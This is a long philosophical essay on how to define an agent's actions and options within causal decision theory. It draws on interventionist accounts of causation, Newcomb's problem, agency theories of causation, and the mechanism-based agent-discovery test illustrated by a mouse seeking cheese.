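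The same slides contain data about a drug that show how much this matters.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 recovered (60%) | 7 of 10 recovered (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 recovered (20%) | 9 of 30 recovered (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |

Both men and women recovered more often without the drug, but the people who took it recovered more often overall, because men recover more often than women and were more likely to take it. If we know only that a stranger took the drug, there is a 75% chance that the stranger is a man, and the right estimate of the stranger's chance of recovery is 50%. Here we are treating taking the drug as an act.

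A doctor deciding whether to give the drug to a patient of unknown sex should reason differently, because giving it will not make the patient more likely to be a man. Half the patients in the study were men. The chance of recovery is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% without it, so the doctor should not give it.

### The paradox of inevitable regret

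The two views are harder to distinguish in one of Pearl's puzzles. Researchers randomly assign 100 students to school A and 100 to school B. Another 200 students choose their own school, and 100 choose each. A year later, everyone takes the same exam. All of the students who chose their school fail, while half of those assigned to each school pass.

Joe is about to choose A, and everyone who chose A failed. Of the 100 students whom the researchers sent to B, 50 passed. About half of the 100 would have chosen B anyway, and we can expect them to have failed like the others who chose it. The 50 who passed must therefore be the ones who would have chosen A. Joe is like them, so he would pass at B. But if he switches to B, he becomes someone who chose B, and all of those students failed. By the same reasoning, he should then go back to A.

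Pearl's solution is that the data describe students who chose a school on their own impressions of it. If Joe uses the data to decide, he is choosing differently and no longer belongs to that group. When he is about to choose A on his first impression, he should switch to B. If he then worries that he has become a typical B student, his worry is evidence that he may not be one, and nobody knows how he will do. If he dismisses the data because he thinks he is good at exams, he is probably typical after all, and he will fail.

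The statistics about people who chose describe their acts, and they are reliable only while the same process produces the choice. Deliberating can change that process, so Joe has a good reason not to treat his own choice as one more data point. But he can't use this reason to work out which variables he chooses, because he must already know that he chooses the school and not the difficulty of the exam.

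In *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, Ismael (2007) tries to explain why people have this inside view only of their own actions. When someone says "I promise", saying it makes it true, so she can't be wrong about it and evidence can't guide her. Ismael thinks decisions work the same way. While a person is deciding, her decision is a free variable for her, and her actions count as interventions. For anyone else, or for her a day later, the decision is an ordinary event with causes.

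This is close to Velleman's idea of epistemic freedom, and it has a similar problem. Ismael extends the special status to any event that depends on the thought or statement representing it, and borrows Velleman's example of a doctor telling a nurse, "You will now take the patient to the X-ray room." The doctor's statement helps make itself true, but it is the nurse who takes the patient.

### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

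The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention without referring to anybody's point of view. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y, and I is something that changes X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I is the only cause of X, so the usual causes of X have no effect on it. Someone who sets the needle of a barometer by hand must hold it so firmly that the air pressure cannot move it.
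2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who gives patients a pill breaks this condition if they recover because they expect the pill to work.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X is a cause of I. An experimenter who wants to know whether barometers cause storms must not look up the air pressure and set the needle to match.
4. I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. If we are testing a fertiliser, we can't also move the treated plants into the sun.

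None of these conditions requires an agent, a choice or a human being, so a natural event can meet all four. Scientists call this a natural experiment. Nor does making a choice freely guarantee that it meets the conditions. The experimenter who matches the needle to the air pressure may do so freely, but the needle will still be correlated with storms that it doesn't cause.

An intervention also doesn't have to be something that anybody could carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly and so break condition 2. Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did. That is a sensible view of causes, but it means that the variables open to intervention include many that no agent can set.

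Pearl's version of an intervention, do(X = x), also requires a definite value, which is relevant to what an option can be. Pearl notes in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that a causal model therefore does not define "paint the wall green or purple". In his example, some visitors to a town with three restaurants wish they had told their taxi driver to take them to either restaurant 2 or restaurant 3. Without instructions, drivers go to restaurant 1 on 80% of trips and to restaurants 2 and 3 on 10% each. If the visitors rule out restaurant 1, it seems the other two should be equally likely.

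But suppose that 10% of the drivers always go to restaurant 3, because it pays them, and that the other 90% go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. If those other drivers all go to restaurant 2 when the visitors rule out restaurant 1, the visitors have a 90% chance of ending up there. The driver still chooses the restaurant, so the visitors' instruction isn't an intervention on it. It seems that the visitors' action is giving the instruction, and that the restaurant is an outcome.

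### The stolen money again

Heckerman and Shachter objected that recognising an intervention requires already knowing some causal facts. In their example, a gift of stolen money violates Woodward's condition 2 if the recipient cares where the money came from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interventionists reply that we need to know some causal facts, but not the one we are trying to discover. To use a gift to find out whether wealth makes people happy, we have to check that the gift doesn't affect their happiness except by making them wealthier. We don't have to know already whether wealth makes them happy. If we did, nobody could learn about causes from experiments, and people plainly do.

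This reply concedes that interventions can't reduce causation to something else, since all four conditions are about causes. But a definition of action needs only an account of causes that leaves out agents, and Woodward's conditions are consistent with one. (Theories that explain causes through choice are another matter.)

Miao tries to remove causal terms as well, by giving a variable Y an extra input, DoY. When DoY is "None", the ordinary inputs determine Y. Otherwise, Y takes the value of DoY. This defines an intervention as a kind of function, but it doesn't answer Heckerman and Shachter. To represent the stolen money this way, we would still have to know whether to draw another arrow from the gift to the person's happiness.

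### Choices as interventions

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used interventions to reinterpret the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. They argued that much of the dispute is about whether an agent calculating expected utility should take as given an event E or an action that brings E about.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, whatever the player does. If the player conditions on taking one box, her expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If she conditions on taking both, it is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. So she should take one box. But she could instead condition on an intervention that makes her take one box or both. An intervention has no causes in the model, so it is not correlated with the prediction. If she thinks there is an even chance that the million is there, one box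 is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. The formula is the same, but now she should take both boxes.

The step from "no causes in the model" to "not correlated with the prediction" relies on the causal Markov condition, which implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or we already know about something they both help to cause.

Stern (2019) points out in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek do not say whether agents should think of themselves as intervening. In Newcomb's problem, the player seems to have good evidence that she is not intervening, because the predictor has foreseen so many choices like hers. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern says a defender of taking both boxes could respond that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors under consideration, and that the rules of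 rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the player should be confident that she isn't making a genuine choice, but the advice to take both boxes is for the case in which she is.

This is close to a definition of action, but a demanding one, because it implies that a person standing in front of two boxes and wondering what to do probably has no choice to make. It is also strange to base advice to her on a possibility she is almost sure is not the case.

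Stern also shows that treating choices as interventions does not always lead to the advice of causal decision theory. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is far more dangerous. If she takes up smoking, there is a less dangerous explanation for the low weight, so she should worry less about the genetic condition. Smoking is therefore good news, even if she intervenes to smoke and even though it doesn't affect the baby's genes.

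A similar problem arises when the agent is unsure of the objective chances. Schwarz's blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* describes a case with two hypotheses. On one, an intervention and an outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. The two events are independent on both hypotheses. If the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, her credence in the outcome is also 0.5. But the intervention is evidence for the hypothesis on which it is more likely, so her credence in the outcome given the intervention is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she acts on that increase, she is relying on a correlation that is unrelated to what she can bring about.

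Stern's solution is to require that, immediately before a genuine choice, each of the agent's options has the same objective chance. An option that is equally likely whatever the hidden facts are gives no information about them. Stern admits that this may seem too strict, since people's genes and upbringing dispose them toward some options before they decide. It does seem too strict as a definition of action. A man who nearly always orders fish would not count as choosing his dinner, and the more settled a person's preferences were, the fewer of her decisions would count as actions.

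### Ortega's definition

Pedro Ortega applies the same idea to how an agent should learn. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015), an agent exchanges signals with the world and has to distinguish its actions from its observations because they call for different changes in belief. The agent learns from observations in the ordinary way, but treats its actions as variables that result from an intervention.

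Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is in the next room, and that the lamp there is on 90% of the time when the room is occupied and 10% of the time when it is empty. If the robot sees that the lamp is on, its credence that someone is there should rise to 90%. If it switches the lamp on by remote control, its credence should stay at 50%. A robot that treated its own action as an observation would wrongly raise its credence to 90% in the second case too.

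Ortega represents the agent's life as a game between two players, I and W (for "world"). I's moves are the agent's actions, and W's moves are its observations. W can also make secret moves, which player I knows about but cannot see. Player I cannot base its own moves on these, so its moves are independent of them, much as interventions are. Ortega compares this to a dream in which other people surprise us, although our own imagination produces everything they say. *Measure-Theoretic Causality* describes a robot whose brain maintains such a barrier between itself and an imaginary friend.

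This is a better account of action than Colbeck and Renner's condition because the player I can respond to what it has seen, so the woman who takes her umbrella when the forecast is bad is acting. But the game begins with the moves already divided between the players. Ortega says people learn where they end and the world begins, as infants learn that their limbs belong to them, but does not claim that the rules of the game explain how people learn this.

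### Whose intervention it is

In Pearl's framework, as Heckerman and Shachter describe it, every variable in the model has its own intervention variable, which either sets it to some value or stays idle. If an action is a variable that an intervention sets, we therefore need to know which interventions belong to the agent.

How an agent treats a variable doesn't settle whether it is one of the agent's actions. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a nurse injects a patient in a drug trial with the drug or with salt water. If the patient later finds out that she got the drug, she should treat this as the result of an intervention, because she learns nothing from it about how ill she was beforehand. Getting the drug therefore fits Ortega's definition of an action, even though it wasn't something she did.

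Even an intervention inside the agent's body may not be her action. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* describes a Newcomb player whose muscles sometimes undergo random electrical fluctuations that make her take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense because they have nothing to do with her character, which is what the predictor studied. But she does not control them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires. Suppose instead that there are no fluctuations and her character fully determines what she does, though the predictor still makes occasional mistakes because his evidence about her character is imperfect. Then nothing can serve as an intervention on her choice, yet she still has a decision to make. The post adds that robots also face decisions, although almost nobody thinks they have a freedom that escapes causation.

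So the definition includes the muscle spasm but excludes the considered choice. Requiring that the agent's own beliefs and desires cause the intervention would exclude the spasm and the coin toss, but it conflicts with Woodward's third condition. Suppose that people who worry about their health take a supplement and also exercise more. Their worry causes them to take the supplement and also protects them from disease through exercise, so taking the supplement is not an intervention with respect to the disease. Choices made for reasons will often fail the condition in this way, because the reasons have other effects. If we drop the condition to include these choices, little remains except the requirement that the agent's reasons cause the event. This is Davidson's definition, and the climber's loosening grip is again a problem for it.

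It may be better to identify the actions first and then treat their link to interventions as a hypothesis. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) do this in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*. They start with a model that assigns a probability distribution over outcomes to each of the decision maker's actions, and then ask which further assumptions would justify representing those actions as interventions. Those assumptions could hold for the doctor with the drug but not for the player with the boxes, and in both cases the decision maker has supplied the list of actions.

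## Choice as the undefined starting point

Johnston, Ong and Williamson let the decision maker say which variables are her actions. Some theorists think we shouldn't try to define action any further. Every theory has to leave some terms undefined, and they argue that choice is a better term to start from than cause, because people who disagree about what causes are can still agree about what they are choosing between. If these theorists are right, we should use choice to explain causation rather than look for a reductive definition of action.

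### Causes defined through decisions

Heckerman and Shachter work this idea out in detail. They borrow acts, consequences and states of the world from Savage, along with his rule that the act and the state together determine the consequence. Unlike Savage, they leave "act" undefined.

In one of their examples, a smoker decides whether to continue or quit, and the only consequences in the model are that she gets cancer or that she doesn't. With two acts and two consequences, there are four possible states.

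| State | If she continues | If she quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets cancer | stays healthy |
| 2 | stays healthy | stays healthy |
| 3 | gets cancer | gets cancer |
| 4 | stays healthy | gets cancer |

She will never know for certain which state she is in. If she quits and stays healthy, she may be in state 1, where quitting kept her healthy, or in state 2, where she would have been healthy anyway.

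A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the person thinks possible, it has the same value whatever she chooses. Formally, if x(S, D) is the value of x in state S when she chooses D, then x(S, D₁) = x(S, D₂) for every such state S and every pair of choices D₁ and D₂. Someone who blames a gene for both smoking and cancer thinks only states 2 and 3 are possible, so for her, cancer is unresponsive to the decision. If she comes to think state 1 is possible too, cancer becomes responsive. On Heckerman and Shachter's definition, she then believes her decision is a cause of cancer.

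Responsiveness differs from correlation. If someone bets on a fair coin toss, she has an even chance of winning whether she picks heads or tails, so her bet and her winning are uncorrelated. But however the coin lands, the other bet would have had the opposite result, so winning is responsive to her bet.

The system also covers causes that nobody chooses directly. Suppose a doctor recommends for or against a drug, the patient takes it or doesn't, and he recovers or doesn't. Each recommendation could lead to any of the four combinations of taking the drug or not and recovering or not, so there are 16 conceivable states. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four in which the patient would do the same thing about the drug after either recommendation but recover after only one. In the remaining 12, the recommendation can affect his recovery only by affecting whether he takes the drug. Taking the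 drug is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. More generally, a set of variables causes x with respect to some decisions if no choice can affect x without affecting something in the set, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition.

One might object that the states in the table already contain causal information, since saying that the smoker is in state 1 means saying that quitting would save her. Heckerman and Shachter reply, in effect, that people find some such questions easy. In their experience, decision makers are comfortable saying whether something will turn out the same whatever they choose, even if they have no view about what a cause is.

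### Why causes depend on the available decisions

The words "with respect to" make causal claims relative to a list of decisions. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer. They imagine two ways to change it, microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception and an operation at birth. Someone might reasonably believe that the microsurgery would change the risk of cancer but the operation would not. For that person, sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second, so we can't answer the question until we specify the decision.

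Adding a decision to a model can therefore change what counts as a cause. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman suppose that the patient's genes affect both whether he takes the drug and whether he recovers. If the only decision is which treatment to assign, his genes are not a cause of anything, because no choice affects them. If gene therapy is also available, a decision can affect his genes, so they can be a cause. But if the therapy also affects his recovery through a side effect, the causes of his recovery are the therapy and the drug, not his genes.

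For Heckerman and Shachter, the decisions in a model don't have to be possible in practice, or at all. Their definition can therefore apply to genes, which presumably affected people's health long before anyone could alter them. Anyone who wants to call the genes a cause can imagine a therapy that changes them, as long as she specifies the therapy.

That answer preserves the ordinary causal claim, but it separates two uses of the word "decision". To explain causes, we need to count anything we can imagine somebody setting as a decision, whereas advice to a patient who asks what to do can include only what the patient can actually do.

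The definitions do not help us make the shorter list. They would still work as intended if we applied them to Savage's omelette with the condition of the sixth egg as the decision and the cook's behaviour as an outcome. The cook can't see inside the egg, so his behaviour would be unresponsive to its condition, while the size of the omelette would be responsive to it. The system implies that nothing causes a decision, but only because its authors stipulate that decisions are under the decision maker's control.

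Shachter and Heckerman later argue, in *Why did they do that?*, that making decisions takes three separate abilities: identifying the alternatives, reasoning about causes, and having preferences over the outcomes. Their example is a driver deciding whether to pay for parking. She should pay if the probability of being caught, multiplied by the fine, is more than the price of parking. But she may also know of a free space nearby, an alternative she couldn't have found by reasoning about fines. Similarly, a patient would want to choose do(disease = false), but her doctor can rarely offer it. They say that people's ability to identify alternatives seems to arise from the experience of free will, and add that some experiments cast doubt on whether humans have free will or only perceive that they do.

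### Dawid's free agent

In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the statistician Philip Dawid treats a cause as something that somebody could manipulate from outside, and calls manipulation an "undefined primitive". An agent has "free choice" among the available actions. The formal language reflects this by assigning probability distributions to outcomes but not to the agent's own actions.

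Dawid's example is someone with a headache who wonders whether to take two aspirins. She has one probability distribution, P₁, for how long the headache would last if she took them, and another, P₀, for how long it would last if she didn't. If L(y) measures how bad it would be for the outcome Y to take the value y, the expected loss from action a is

L(a) = E[L(Y)], where Y has the distribution Pₐ

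and she should choose the action with the smaller expected loss. She never needs a probability that she will take the aspirins. Spohn reaches the same conclusion by arguing that such probabilities would play no part in her choice, whereas Dawid builds it into the notation.

To estimate P₁ and P₀, she may want to use records of what happened to other people. Dawid therefore gives the decision variable, F, a third value for leaving the treatment to whatever normally determines it. Whether a person takes aspirin, T, is then an ordinary random variable, whereas the other two values of F fix it. She can apply the records directly to her own decision if, given T, the outcome has the same distribution for every value of F. Pearl's drug data don't meet this condition, because men were more likely than women to take the drug and also more likely to recover whether or not they took it.

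Taking aspirin is an action variable for the person with the headache and an outcome variable in the records of everyone else, even though they all took the same tablets. Dawid's notation separates these two roles better than a single variable could, because the person using it has already said which choice is hers.

### Causal beliefs recovered from preferences

Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024) seems to require less. It derives an agent's beliefs about causes from her preferences between interventions alone.

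In their example, the US Federal Reserve is choosing an interest rate. Inflation is low if the rate is high, and high if the rate is low. Employment is high unless the rate is high and growth is low. Writing 1 for high and 0 for low, the Fed's utility is 2 × employment − inflation. If its credence in high growth is p, a high rate has an expected utility of 2p and a low rate has an expected utility of 1, so it should prefer the high rate when p is more than a half. A conditional action that sets the rate high if growth is high and low otherwise would do better still, with an expected utility of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

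The theorem reverses this reasoning by deriving a causal model from preferences. If the Fed's preferences satisfy five axioms, there is a causal model, together with a probability distribution and a utility function, on which it always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. One axiom implies, roughly, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else, and another rules out causal loops. A preference can reveal a causal belief. If the Fed is indifferent between setting a high rate and setting a high rate while also forcing inflation to be low, the natural explanation is that it expects a high rate to lower inflation anyway. The Fed might instead not care about inflation, but a stronger version of one axiom excludes that kind of indifference, and the preferences then determine a single causal model.

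This result is valuable to anyone who doubts that causal beliefs can be tied to behaviour. But the theorem does not derive the list of actions. The agent has to rank every intervention on every endogenous variable, and in the example both inflation and employment are endogenous. The Fed must therefore rank the action of directly making inflation low and employment high. That action has a utility of 2 whatever growth turns out to be, the highest any action could achieve, but no central bank can perform it. Savage's theorem also requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform.

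Halpern and Piermont allow interventions only on endogenous variables, whereas Spohn and Miao look for actions among the exogenous ones. The disagreement is not deep, because which variables the modeller treats as exogenous depends on whose choice is being modelled. In Halpern and Piermont's model, an equation keeps the interest rate at its previous level unless the Fed intervenes, and the intervention replaces that equation. They note that a company deciding whether to borrow would treat the same rate as exogenous, since it has to take the rate as given.

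### Causes as means for a free agent

Heckerman, Shachter and Dawid want a theory that statisticians and analysts can use. In 1993, the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price made a more ambitious claim, that the idea of causation comes from agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they define A as a cause of B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Bringing about A is effective if B is more probable, assuming the agent freely brings about A, than it would be otherwise. A storm is more likely when the barometer reading is low, but no more likely if someone decides to push the needle down, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

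An obvious objection is that the definition is circular, because "bringing about" means causing. Menzies and Price answer by comparing causes with colours. Many philosophers say that to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. This could also seem circular, but we can teach a child what "looks red" means by showing her tomatoes and fire engines, without first defining "red". Menzies and Price think we learn what "bringing about" means in a similar way. From an early age, everyone has experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and we can point to this experience without using the word "cause".

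Woodward objected that much of what people learn about causes is practical skill, which doesn't come from conscious experiences. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense used in job advertisements, where "teaching experience" means having taught, not just having watched other people teach.

That is a good reply to Woodward, and it may well explain how a child gets the idea of a cause. It is less useful for classifying unfamiliar cases. Someone who has learned what "looks red" means can check a new object by looking at it, but someone who has learned what acting is by acting has no similar way to check whether a thermostat acts. Menzies and Price also describe the relevant experiences as ones in which the earlier event is "an action of our own", so their examples help only people who can already tell which events are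 their own actions.

Price now thinks the original paper claimed too much. He accepts that agency can't explain what causation is made of, because agency is itself a kind of causation. He prefers to ask why creatures like us came to talk about causes. Our ancestors had to be agents to develop this way of talking, but they did not have to think of themselves as agents. A theorist can describe what they did in causal terms without circularity, because the ancestors themselves didn't need those terms.

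In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin use agency for a similar purpose. On Woodward's account, we need some causal knowledge to recognise an intervention, so it is unclear how anyone first acquires causal knowledge. They propose that we first acquire it through agency. *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) questions whether agency can explain everything about how we use causal language. Even if Price's history is complete, it begins with creatures that are already agents and doesn't explain what makes them agents.

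### Causes that no agent could bring about

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody can move a plate. Menzies and Price reply that we can extend the idea of a cause from cases we can manipulate to cases that resemble them. Seismologists build small models of the plates and produce small earthquakes in them. If the real plates are like the models in their basic, non-causal features, we can infer that friction caused the real earthquake.

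Woodward doubts that the resemblance can be non-causal. Small models often mislead people because a process that hardly matters in a tank of sand matters a great deal across a continent. A good model of the plates has the same causal processes as the plates themselves, so we must already understand causes to know which models to trust.

We could say that friction causes earthquakes because an agent who could move the plates would thereby produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this kind of explanation becomes strange for the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist. It is hard to imagine what an agent could have done there.

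Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone believes there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever run an experiment. Woodward must use some principle to extend conclusions from experiments on Earth to the inside of the sun, perhaps that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, and an agency theorist can use the same principle. This seems right as a defence of the agency theory of causes. But the agent in the definition now has powers that no real agent has, much like Heckerman and Shachter's imaginary therapy, and we can't learn a real agent's options by asking what such an agent could do.

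### Options and fixtures

In Price's general description of deliberation, the deliberator divides the facts into options, which she thinks she can settle by choosing, and fixtures, which are everything else. She controls some options directly and can achieve others by means of those. Whatever she knows, or could find out before she chooses, must be a fixture, because she can't treat something both as information for her decision and as something the decision will settle. Heckerman and Shachter likewise say that nobody can observe a responsive variable before choosing.

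This gives us at least a partial test. The cook could have someone hold the egg up to a lamp before he decides, so the egg's condition isn't one of his options. The test only works in one direction, though. A person betting on a coin that hasn't landed yet may have no way to find out how it will land, but that doesn't make the landing one of her options.

Price also thinks that the division varies with people's circumstances and interests. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody blames a stranger in a distant city, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had turned up with the medicine. Woodward says this is because we don't treat the stranger's visit as a serious possibility. In Price's terms, we treat the stranger's behaviour as a fixture. Price also imagines agents who live in a part of the universe where time seems to run the other way. They would disagree with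 us about which events are causes and which are effects, but he thinks neither side would be mistaken, just as two neighbouring peoples can each correctly call the other foreigners.

If an agent's options are whatever she takes herself to be able to settle, then the distinction between her options and what she treats as fixed comes before any causal judgement, and different agents can draw it differently. But this criterion depends on what the agent believes, and she can be wrong. A man whose arm was paralysed overnight believes he can use it to switch off the alarm, but he can't.

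### Causal claims as claims an agent could test

We could also base causation on choice by asking how someone would show that a causal claim was false. If it is false that a match will light if struck, anyone who can strike the match can refute the claim by striking it and watching. An agent who can't reach the match can't test the claim this way, so its content depends on what agents are able to do. The same approach applies in physics. If a person can choose the height from which to drop an object, and a camera records its fall, she can test the law of gravity for every height she can choose.

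On this approach, an agent's predictions about her own actions differ from her predictions about matches. If she announces that she will raise her arm, she can refute the announcement by keeping her arm down, so she can't treat the announcement as a law of nature. An agent can believe that it has a choice to make even if it also believes that a deterministic machine produces its actions. Suppose the agent is a program that knows exactly which computer it is running on. It could try to work out what the computer will do at noon and then do something else. But it would have to run through every step the computer takes up to noon, and it wouldn't finish until noon had passed.

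This neatly reconciles the two beliefs, but it takes an agent's ability to act as basic without trying to define it. We also can't define actions as the events whose predictions an agent can refute, because the circuit that outputs the opposite of any prediction it reads would then be acting.

A critic might say that tests don't require choice. To test the claim about the match, we need to know that it would be false if someone struck the match and it didn't light, but we don't need to assume that anyone could have struck it. On this view, counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if things were different) are more basic than choice.

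But counterfactuals may be no easier to define. A natural explanation of why people think about what would have happened is that it helps them decide well. Explaining how it helps requires saying that they would do worse without it, which is another counterfactual. An evolutionary explanation has the same problem, since it says that creatures that considered alternatives left more descendants than they otherwise would have. Some people conclude that counterfactuals can be explained only by using counterfactuals. This suggests that defining "can" as "would if" replaces one undefined term with another, though such explanations may still be useful.

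### Which circles are harmful

A circular account can still be informative. If we define a parent as someone who has a child, and a child as someone who has a parent, we say something true about how the two words are related. Anyone who understands one word can use it to learn the other, but the two definitions together won't help her work out which people in a room are parents.

Circular accounts of causation can also be wrong, which shows that they have content. Woodward's account is circular because it defines interventions in causal terms, but it still conflicts with a rival theory over an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. On Woodward's account, the failure caused the death, because the plant would have lived if an intervention had made the gardener water it. On the rival theory, the failure was not a cause, because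 a continuous physical process must connect a cause to its effect and transfer something like energy, and a failure to water transfers nothing.

These theorists can therefore reasonably leave choice undefined in much of their work, where the agent is already known and they don't need to find one. Dawid can tell the person with the headache how to use other people's records, because she knows she can choose whether to take the tablets. Heckerman and Shachter can help a doctor say what she means by a cause, and Price can explain why agents have causal concepts.

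The policy fails when we are unsure which variables are actions. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are unresponsive to the player's decision if that decision is what she does in front of the boxes, but responsive if it is what sort of character to have and the predictor studied her character. Heckerman and Shachter's definitions apply equally well to either decision and give us no reason to prefer one.

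Combining these accounts of causation with definitions of action that rely on causes, such as Davidson's and Schwarz's, is circular. Someone who wants to discover the actions in an unfamiliar system has to start with causal facts that she can establish without knowing where the agent is.

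## Actions as variables that would change if their effects changed

An observer can often find out whether something would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects, without already knowing whether it is an agent. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does in each situation.

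This definition is circular for our purposes because it contains the word "actions". But Kenton and colleagues also turn it into a test for the variables in a causal model, and the test doesn't refer to actions.

### Mechanism variables

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is D → X → U.

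The test also needs a mechanism variable for each of these ordinary variables, describing how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The value of M(X), the mechanism variable of X, is the chance that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, 0.75. The value of M(U) is the chance that the cheese is on the right, 0.9. M(D) is the mouse's decision rule, which in this simple case is the direction it takes.

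Researchers who use causal models often assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, some countries have more mountains than others, but the physical law that makes high places colder is the same in all of them. Kenton and colleagues think agents are an exception, because an agent's decision rule depends on what effects its actions will have. They therefore allow arrows from one mechanism variable to another.

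An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Suppose the mouse faces the same task many times and learns only from earlier rounds. The experimenter intervenes on M(U) by putting the cheese on the left in most rounds and waiting until the mouse has settled into new habits. She intervenes on U itself by giving or withholding the cheese in a single round after the mouse has finished learning.

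### Moving the cheese

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so it should go right. Changing the mechanisms changes these probabilities.

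| Where the mouse ends up | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the side it chose, 75% of the time | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| On the side it chose, 75% of the time | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| On the side it chose, 25% of the time | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| On the right, whatever it chose | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
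| On the right, whatever it chose | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese, the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. In the last two rows, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, so it has no reason to change direction when the cheese moves.

Kenton and colleagues call the change in those two rows a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary causes. Here, X no longer depends on D.

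### The edge test

The experimenter begins by finding out which mechanisms respond to which. She holds all the other variables fixed, varies one, and sees whether another changes. The mouse model has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. She then looks for arrows that are terminal. An arrow from M(W) to M(V) is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. M(V) still responds to M(W) when she cuts W off from everything it directly affects.
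2. M(V) does not respond to M(W) when she cuts V off from everything it directly affects.

The modeller makes the cuts with structural mechanism interventions on the affected variables. V is an action variable (called a "decision" in the paper) if at least one terminal arrow points into M(V). If that arrow comes from M(W), W is a utility variable, something the agent wants for its own sake.

Condition 1 distinguishes ends from means. The mouse's decision rule responds to the odds of getting the cheese, and U has no effects in the model to cut off, so the arrow from M(U) to M(D) meets this condition. The rule also responds to the ice, but the mouse stops adapting to the ice if the experimenter makes its chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up. The arrow from M(X) to M(D) is therefore not terminal.

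Condition 2 separates changes that happen because of a variable's effects from changes that would happen anyway. The mouse stops responding to the odds for the cheese once its choice has no effect. The arrow from M(U) to M(D) therefore meets both conditions, and D is the action variable.

Another of the paper's examples shows why condition 2 matters. Suppose engineers worry that a system for recommending articles will push people towards extreme opinions, because such people's clicks are easier to predict. They therefore reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, not for actual clicks. If they built that model from past users' clicks, the mechanism for predicted clicks would change whenever people reacted differently to recommendations. But predicted clicks have no effects in the causal model, so this change doesn't depend on their effects. The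 recommendation is therefore an action variable, but predicted clicks are not. The arrows between mechanisms also show that the system's recommendations adapt indirectly to how people's opinions change, which an earlier diagram of the same design did not show.

### Options, phobias and the climber

Davidson's analysis of ability asked what a person would do if he had different desires, but decision theory holds desires fixed. The edge test changes the effects of behaviour and can leave desires unchanged. Savage's cook, with the same desires he has now, would throw the egg away if he knew that using it would ruin the omelette. We could therefore count an act as one of his options if he would do it under some change in its effects, even if he doesn't actually choose it.

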